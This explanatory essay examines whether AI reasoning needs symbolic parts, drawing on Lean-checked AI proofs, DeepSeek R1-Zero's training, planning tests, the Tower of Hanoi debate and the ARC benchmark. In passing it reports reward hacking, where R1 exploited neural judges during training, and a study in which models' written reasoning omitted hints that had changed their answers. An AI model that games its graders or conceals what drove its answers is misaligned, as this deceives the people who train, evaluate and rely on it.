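Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind disclosed whether Lean had checked any of the proofs used to train these models. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning, while DeepMind said that it had trained on theorem-proving data, among other kinds.

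DeepSeek described its method in more detail when it released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. This model also solved five of the 2025 problems in ordinary language. During training, its proofs were graded by a second network, which had learned from proofs graded by human experts. This suggests that a trained network can replace Lean as the proof checker during training, at least for olympiad problems, although ordinary programs may have checked some of the data used to train the starting model.

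### Open problems in 2026

By the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, AI companies were already testing their models on problems that no mathematician had solved. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, so even the final check did not require Lean.

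Later releases usually came with a Lean version. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. The model found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and "afterward" the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it had used Lean in training.

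The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can later reach unlimited speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof was made up of around 10,000 copies of an unreleased model working at the same time. The copies exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI's staff used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect useful ideas from different groups and pass them on.

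The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Lean therefore checked the complete proof only after the agents had found it. But the agents could also run code during the search, and OpenAI did not say whether they had tested smaller steps in Lean, or whether Lean had helped to train the model.

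Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used language models to help prove that the Euler equations, a version without friction, can break down in a similar way when a force acts on the fluid. They also used Lean to verify their proof, Scientific American reported.

On 6 October OpenAI released far more results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the number at 372. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs had Lean versions, and more would follow. OpenAI released some proofs without a Lean version, so the search can't have required a complete Lean proof.

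Three weeks later OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The proof relied on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The equation is a little like the new points AlphaGeometry adds, except that here a language model also wrote the rest of the argument. The timing suggests that the Lean version was translated from a finished proof, though Lean may have been used on parts of it earlier.

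OpenAI published two other results that day. One was a disproof of a widely used assumption about how hard certain logical problems are, which OpenAI had also checked in Lean. The other was a mathematical foundation for the theory of quarks, and OpenAI relied on experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, to review the argument.

### VP and VNP

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP differs from VNP, within four hours of each other. The problem is easiest to explain with two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

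determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The determinant still has a fast method for larger grids, because its minus signs make many terms cancel. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

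An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's version ran to about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). These accounts establish that Lean checked both proofs, but not whether either model also used Lean while searching for a proof.

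A model that can write 73,000 lines of Lean has almost certainly learned from existing Lean code in its training data, as it learned French from French text. It would be more significant if Lean had also been used in the training method to check the model's own attempts, as it was for AlphaProof, but whether this happened is unclear from the accounts of these proofs.

### What Marcus asked

Marcus (2026) raised this issue the day after OpenAI's large October release. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, he complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the system's architecture. He asked whether the system had written each proof in one attempt and then verified it with "the symbolic system Lean", or had worked iteratively. He also asked how often the system failed, how OpenAI had trained it, and what other data OpenAI had generated for training.

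He thought the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or only a "clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that worked because proofs can be checked and would be no use outside mathematics.

These were the right questions, though OpenAI had answered some of them in part. It had explained a month earlier that the Navier–Stokes agents worked together for days, which is iterative, and that the Lean version of the whole proof came afterwards. In its October announcement, OpenAI also said that the published files included ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had attempted. So the claim that nothing was known about failures was exaggerated, but the complaint about training was justified.

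OpenAI described the model behind the Erdős result as general-purpose. If that is accurate, such a model could do original mathematics without special training for it, which is relevant to Marcus's worry about generality. But that was an earlier model, and a general-purpose model could still have been trained with feedback from Lean, among many other sources.

Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had discussed the importance of checking in March 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, they explored how AI could help solve many lesser-known problems, especially where verification is strong. They also thought that frontier research still depended on human judgment, creativity and careful choice of goals. AI models made a great deal of progress on frontier problems in the following months, but the point about verification still fits Marcus's concern. If AI has improved fastest where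 answers are easy to check, its success in mathematics may not carry over to subjects such as history or politics.

### Why Lean's role matters

The three uses of Lean have different implications for whether symbols were necessary. If Lean only checks a finished proof, it played no part in finding that proof. Such a result would count against the strict reading, on which the model's own design must contain symbolic machinery. It would also count against the system reading, provided that no other symbolic program helped in training or search and that the final check doesn't itself count as a necessary part.

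That distinction disappears if the model makes many attempts and Lean picks out the successful ones. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, independently each time. The chance of at least one correct proof in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a network has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is about 99.3%. The network is no better than before, but because Lean can pick out the correct proof, the whole system almost always succeeds. Marcus's question about failures is therefore closely related to the one about Lean. A high failure rate would mean that the system's success depended heavily on the checker, even if it checked only complete proofs.

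A second network could check the proofs instead of Lean, but even a low error rate could leave many wrong proofs among those it accepted. Of the 500 attempts, about 5 would be right and 495 wrong. If the network accepted every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones, it would accept about 5 of each, so half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean's near-perfect accuracy is therefore most valuable when correct proofs are rare, as they presumably are on the hardest problems.

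Lean can contribute even more when it gives feedback during the search, because it flags a mistake before the network builds on it. AlphaProof could not work without this feedback. The 2025 olympiad models, which have a different design, can do without it on school-level problems, but the proofs of those problems are far shorter than the proofs of autumn 2026. A company could test whether Lean is necessary for research by giving the same model the same open problems with and without access to Lean, and publishing how many it solved each way.

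Lean's role in training is the hardest to assess from outside. A model trained on feedback from Lean's proof checks might later write correct proofs in English with no symbolic program running, as AlphaGo Zero's network played well without search after training with it. Such a model would contradict the strict reading but not the system reading. DeepSeek's learned judge is evidence that networks can get the necessary feedback without Lean. Nobody has published a similar test for research-level mathematics.

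### Trusting the proofs

Lean has made the biggest difference to how much people can trust the new proofs. Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had understood any of the October proofs, but that he was "pretty sure" of the one for the Unique Games Conjecture, which had a Lean certificate. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for many years and found the written proof bewildering. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributed mathematicians' confidence in the Navier–Stokes result to the Lean check. This supports one of Marcus's more lasting arguments for symbols, that they let people verify what a system has done.

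Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal theorem matches the one people care about. A wrong definition or an extra assumption could turn a famous conjecture into a much easier statement, and Lean would still accept a valid proof of it. 新智元 made this point about VP and VNP, where someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. That takes far less work than checking 73,000 lines of proof.

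The formal theorem may also cover only part of a paper's results. In December OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional shapes, which disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture with a space that matches an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted a proof about one such space, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but readers have to rely on the written proof for the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

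## Can a network learn to reason without a symbolic part?

AI companies rarely explain how they train the models that write proofs in plain English, so it is hard to tell how much symbolic programs contributed to them. DeepSeek, a partial exception, published the training method for its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The network has no symbolic module, and in the simplest version of the method nobody shows it how to reason. But ordinary programs grade its answers during training, and people disagree about whether that makes the result a hybrid.

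### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model, V3-Base, and used it to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question, with instructions to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It writes 16 responses, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program marks every response. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Responses also earn a reward for following the required format.
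3. The training software compares each response's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The result of the comparison is called the group-relative advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside the reward for format:

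| Right answers out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for much more than one of many successes on an easy question. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, the network learns nothing from the comparison, so the method can only strengthen reasoning that the network already produces at least occasionally. Two other terms in the formula stop the network from changing too much at once. One limits the credit for making any one response more likely, and the other penalises the network for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

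During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its responses became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. It also checked its work or tried another approach more often. DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of these habits, but V3-Base's training data presumably included many worked solutions, so R1-Zero did not have to develop the habits from scratch.

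### o1, o3 and planning without tools

OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training could work, though it did not publish most of the details. It released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, and that accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. o1's successor, o3, became known for its results on the ARC puzzles, and did well on the AIME even without tools.

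Planning is a more demanding test of whether reasoning needs symbols, because symbolic programs have long been very good at it. A planning problem lists the objects in a situation, a goal, and the available actions. For example, the action "drive" might require a truck in one city and a road to another, and its effect is to move the truck to the second city. The rule works for any truck and any pair of cities, so it is the kind of operation over variables that Marcus had in mind.

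Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on 360 new problems of this kind, and later added a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They switched tools off. They also made a second version of every problem by replacing all the names with random strings, so that "truck" and "drive" no longer meant anything. These are the numbers of problems solved:

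| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best symbolic planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better overall than a symbolic program that had won its category in the 2023 planning competition. When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, it did slightly worse than the program. Memory may have helped it, since its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight types of problem despite the random names. But on the four types it never recognised, it failed on only seven of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names. Such a small drop is hard to explain if the model depends on familiar words.

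The results varied widely by type of problem. Gemini solved all 45 problems of one type, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues note that symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. The planners typically needed only seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models used orders of magnitude more energy.

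### Is the result purely neural?

The case for calling R1-Zero purely neural is that nobody built rules, variables or operations for reasoning into the network. The program that marks its maths problems during training only checks whether the final number matches the known answer. This checker contains no method for finding the number, and the finished model runs without the checker. A program also compared the outputs of 2012's image classifiers with the correct labels during training, and hardly anyone calls those networks hybrids.

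The marking programs do more for R1-Zero than this comparison suggests. They let it learn from its own new attempts without a person grading each one. For programming problems, they run the code the model has written, which is symbol manipulation. Their accuracy also matters, because a model might learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to judge reasoning for this reason. Under the system reading, all this is a reasonable case for calling R1-Zero a hybrid. It gives less support to the claim that such training needs a symbolic program, since DeepSeekMath-V2 later learned to write proofs from a neural judge.

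A model's written steps can also record variable bindings. If it writes "let *x* = 3" and uses *x* twenty lines later, the network can look up the value in the text. Someone who accepts the functional reading could say that the network has learned to manipulate symbols, and that it does some of this in text people can read.

But the text leaves out some of what the network does. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and R1 in 39%. So some written steps may be like the labels on Fodor and Pylyshyn's first network, which meant something to the reader but didn't affect how the machine ran.

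In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus compared language models to Kahneman's fast System 1 and classical AI to the deliberate System 2, and proposed combining them. Reasoning models use a neural network for both. Their success at competition maths and planning suggests that System 2 doesn't have to come from classical AI, at least for problems like these. Marcus also argued that networks only approximate functions, which is "not the same thing as learning a function". If he is right, even a network that solves many small problems should fail when the same procedure has to run for much longer.

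### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of this idea because one short procedure solves it at any size. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and moves the others on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so every extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

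In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025): swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules, and because the models might already have seen the answers to well-known maths tests. They gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, did not let it run code, and used a simulator to check each move.

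On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds failed almost completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves.

As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Performance also did not improve when the prompt included the solution procedure, so that the models only had to follow it.

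The models were also inconsistent between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the river puzzle might be rarer on the web. If so, the result fits Marcus's view that networks depend on having seen similar examples.

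Marcus called the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs" and concluded that language models were no substitute for conventional algorithms. He is clearly right about the Tower of Hanoi, which a few lines of code solve perfectly, but this doesn't show that a system needs such code inside it in order to reason.

### Replies and follow-up tests

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment had three faults:

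- The models had a limit on how much they could write, and sometimes stopped early on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- Some of the river puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the models still got a zero.
- Writing out every move tests patience more than understanding. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right.

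Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, which Marcus dismissed as an error-ridden joke. Its first calculation greatly overstated how much text the models needed. The corrected calculation showed that they had room for about 12 disks, well beyond the point where their accuracy collapsed. Lawsen also ran only a few trials. But the reply was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

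They rejected the other two objections. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before running out of space. A model that writes a well-known program may have seen it in training. Lawsen's test shows that the models could produce the right procedure, but an ordinary interpreter would have to carry it out. This result supports Marcus's view of hybrids as much as his opponents' view.

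Other researchers then repeated the experiments with changes:

- Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. But when they used only river puzzles that have a solution, it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.
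- *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, although neither model ever had its output cut off.

The output limit therefore explains little of the collapse. A better explanation is that small errors add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* moves is *pⁿ*:

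| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if *p* = 99% | Chance of success if *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to collapse between five and eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even if it used the correct procedure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that failures like these are mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to reason. They tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 steps in one response, and Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four steps.

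Sinha and colleagues also found that errors are not really independent. Models without written reasoning, including larger ones, became more likely to make a mistake when their earlier text contained mistakes, but reasoning models did not.

This weakens the claim that the models had no general procedure, but they were still unreliable. An ordinary program that applies a rule to variables is as accurate on move 1,000 as on move 1. Whether a system fails in planning or in execution hardly matters for the robust intelligence that Marcus wanted.

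Language models can be made far more reliable by checking them against one another. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

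*pᵏ* ÷ (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

With *p* = 99% and a lead of four votes, about one move in 100 million is wrong, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues did this with relatively small models that did not use long written reasoning. However, people had divided the task into steps, and an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the position from one call to the next. This is plainly a hybrid under the system reading, although the symbolic part never chose a move.

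Newer models can solve harder puzzles on their own before failing. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of increasingly difficult puzzles. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, while the other four models, including GPT-5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed. All six models failed on some puzzles as the difficulty rose.

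Utsho and colleagues interpret the sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. The table above is a reason to doubt this, since even a small, constant error rate produces a sudden drop when each level multiplies the number of steps.

### A hybrid robot and a neural one

Marcus found stronger support in *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, February 2026), a robot study that compared a hybrid directly with a neural network. The researchers simulated a robot arm that played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks. The neural system was π0, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions to the three-block puzzle.

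The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks. It used these and labels that people had added to build a symbolic description of the possible moves. A conventional planning program then found a sequence of moves, while one neural network located the blocks and others controlled the arm.

Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received each step of a correct plan as an instruction:

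| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training, in megajoules | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt, in kilojoules | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid took 34 minutes to train, while each version of π0 took about 40 hours. The hybrid also used roughly a tenth as much energy per attempt when there were three blocks, partly because it could run without a graphics processor.

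Marcus described the study as a replication of Apple's result, but Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures with three blocks to inaccurate movements, not to choosing the wrong move. A rough calculation supports this. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves, and a robot that completes each move 87% of the time would finish about 0.87⁷ = 38% of puzzles, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. The moves were not independent, since many attempts failed early and most of the others succeeded, but the small gap between 38% and 34% suggests that poor planning caused few of the failures.

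The version of π0 that was given a correct plan did worse than π0 alone, possibly because it had to learn a wider variety of instructions. If π0 had lacked only a symbolic planner, a correct plan should have fixed the problem, so the planner can't account for the hybrid's whole advantage. Some of it probably came from the hybrid's other parts, such as separate networks for separate skills and a system that measured each block's position relative to the gripper.

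The four-block puzzle is better evidence for Marcus's view. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the movements for the three-block puzzle, while the hybrid's planner could find a new solution.

Even so, the study shows only that one hybrid was better and more efficient than one neural model on a task with simple, fixed rules. When Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to plan the moves from pictures, it produced the best possible plan 84% of the time and an invalid one 16% of the time. That isn't reliable enough for a factory, but it shows that a neural model could usually plan the moves. Marcus himself pointed out that the hybrid was "purpose-built" and that he would prefer a general system.

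The claim about efficiency has held up on real robots, though the savings were smaller. *SkipVLA* (2026) describes adding conventional planning to two neural models that pick up and place objects. This is closer to a fair comparison because the neural model is the same with and without the planner. In successful trials, the planner reduced energy use by an average of 52.4% for one model and 29.1% for the other. The planner wasn't necessary, since the neural models could also complete tasks without it.

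### Beyond questions with checkable answers

R1-Zero's training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. That leaves out tasks like the one Marcus proposed in 2018, answering open-ended questions about a video, unless practice on maths and code also improves performance on them.

R1-Zero's improvement was limited. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it did poorly at writing and answering general questions. DeepSeek made the finished R1 better at these by training it separately, with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, material from other subjects, and neural judges trained to recognise what people find helpful. R1's better writing is therefore not evidence that skill at maths carries over to writing. DeepSeek used the neural judges only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led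 the model to exploit them.

OpenAI saw a similar pattern with o1-preview. People who compared its answers and GPT-4o's to open-ended questions strongly preferred o1-preview's for data analysis, programming and maths, but not for some writing tasks.

Gains on one checkable task don't always carry over even to another checkable task. In the tests by Utsho and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro was by far the best at finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, succeeding up to the sixth level, but it collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. This could reflect differences in the models' training tasks, which the companies have not disclosed. The planning results are more encouraging, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on several types of problem that looked unfamiliar, but a program can check plans too. None of these studies measures how much training only on problems with checkable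 answers improves a model's judgement about a film or a historical argument.

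## What does the ARC puzzle benchmark show?

Long multiplication and planning follow rules that people wrote down long ago, so a language model may have learned them from its training data. The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are meant to prevent this. Each has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. François Chollet, who published ARC in 2019 while working at Google, expected that deep learning would need to be combined with a search over programs. Supporters and critics of that idea have both used ARC scores as evidence.

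### Chollet's argument and forecasts

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguished skill from how efficiently a system acquires it. A chess program can play very well without being intelligent, because its builders can give it skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level on unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less experience is the more intelligent.

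A fair test therefore has to control what the solver knows beforehand. Chollet limited ARC to something close to core knowledge, the psychologists' term for what people understand from birth or very early childhood:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect one another by contact.
- Some processes have a goal, such as reaching a place by an efficient route.
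- People can count, compare and add small numbers.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, copied, or inside one another.

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver then gets one more input and has to produce its output with every cell correct. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private. Each puzzle was solved by at least one of three people he tested.

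Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". This claim covered only the methods of 2019, and he called his broader claims about ARC "highly speculative". He also described a possible solver. Its builders would write a small programming language that included core knowledge, and it would search for a program in that language that turned each example input into its output.

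By 2024 Chollet was more definite. In a June interview with Patel, he described language models as an off-ramp on the road to AGI. He thought the best approach was "deep learning-guided program search", a hybrid in which a network suggests which programs to try. That December, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC contests and official tests, was about to release a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. In its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new set even with a great deal of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

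### One puzzle, three methods

Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. The digits stand for colours, with 0 for the background:

```
 Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 0 3    0 0 0       2 2 0    0 2 2       5 0 0
1 0 0 →  0 0 1       2 0 0 →  0 0 2       0 0 6 →  ?
1 1 0    0 1 1       0 0 4    0 0 0       0 6 6
```

A program-search solver has a list of grid operations, such as "keep the largest object", "rotate" and "mirror left to right". It tries each operation alone, then every pair, and runs each candidate on the examples. "Keep the largest object, then rotate anticlockwise" gives the right output for the first example but not the second. "Keep the largest object, then mirror" works for both, so the solver runs it on the test grid and gets 0 0 0, 6 0 0, 6 6 0.

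Searching for a program that combines grid operations is symbol manipulation, since the operations work on any grid. The drawback is that the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. The solver also cannot find a rule that its operations cannot express.

A neural solver can work without such operations. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer reads each pair of grids as a sequence of symbols and learns to predict the next symbol. It trains during the test on the examples from all the puzzles, with a separate learned list of numbers for each puzzle, and then generates the missing output. Many such solvers also make extra practice examples, for instance by replacing one colour with another in both grids. Their builders supply the assumption that the particular colours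 don't matter, but not the rule of any puzzle.

A reasoning model can instead read the digits as text and write possible rules in words. It might propose "remove the small shape and flip the other one", check this rule against the examples and then apply it. The model doesn't need another program to run the rule, but it can make mistakes when applying it.

### From the 2020 contest to o3

Program search did best at first. Johan Sokrates Wind won a 2020 Kaggle contest with a solver that combined more than 100 hand-written grid functions and used no neural network. It solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% that same year, GPT-4 later scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Networks had grown much larger over that period, so these results supported people who doubted that scaling would be enough.

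Two methods then raised the scores quickly. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and ran them on the examples to find the ones that worked. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, puts his score at about 50%. With enough attempts, GPT-4o could often write a correct program, and the interpreter could identify it, much as Lean identifies a correct proof.

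The other method was to train a network further on the examples in each puzzle. A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest this way, scoring 53.5%. ARC Prize credits this kind of training, together with the altered practice examples, for the winning scores in 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI's o3 overtook them all that December. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little:

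| System | What it searched or adjusted | Score on the original ARC | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's solver (2020) | Combinations of hand-written functions | 21% | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Nothing | 5% | – |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method (2024) | Python programs | about 50% | – |
| The ARChitects (2024) | A network's weights | 53.5% | $0.20 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts (2024) | Text | 75.7% | $26 |
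| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (2024) | Text | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so nobody knows how much it helped.

### Was o3 searching for programs?

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He took the result as proof that "architecture is everything", arguing that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computation. He also thought it supported his theory that an ordinary language model retrieves small programs it has memorised. In his view, o3 combined such programs into new ones. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, each a program in ordinary language, while another model judged which were promising.

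He said o3 differed in two ways from what he had recommended. Its programs are written in English, which an interpreter cannot run, so the system has no reliable way to test them. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that experts had labelled, and could not have learned to reason on its own.

OpenAI's researchers described o3 more simply. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes one of them, Nat McAleese, who called o3's predecessor, o1, "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) and said o3 came from more of the same training. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind objected to the idea of adding search to such models.

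ARC Prize's own figures give some support to the simpler account. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 wrote 33.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) for 100 puzzles, and with 1,024 attempts it wrote 5.7 billion. In both cases it used about 56,000 tokens per attempt. Most of the enormous cost therefore came from repeating the same kind of attempt 1,024 times, whereas Chollet attributed it to a search with a great deal of backtracking. The extra attempts raised the score by only 12 points, and o3 already had most of its advantage over GPT-4o with six attempts.

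A single attempt could still have included a search, since a model can propose a rule, reject it and try another within 56,000 tokens. Whether this counts as searching for a program depends partly on the definition. If anything that works like a program search counts, Chollet has a reasonable case. His other point, about expert examples, has not held up well, because DeepSeek's R1-Zero managed without them a month later.

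Chollet continued to favor programs that a computer can run. In January 2025, he and his ARC Prize co-founder, Mike Knoop, started the company Ndea to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning.

### ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles usually combine several rules. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next month scored about 3%. Chollet's forecast of under 30% was right by a wide margin, although it was about a different version, the o3 preview.

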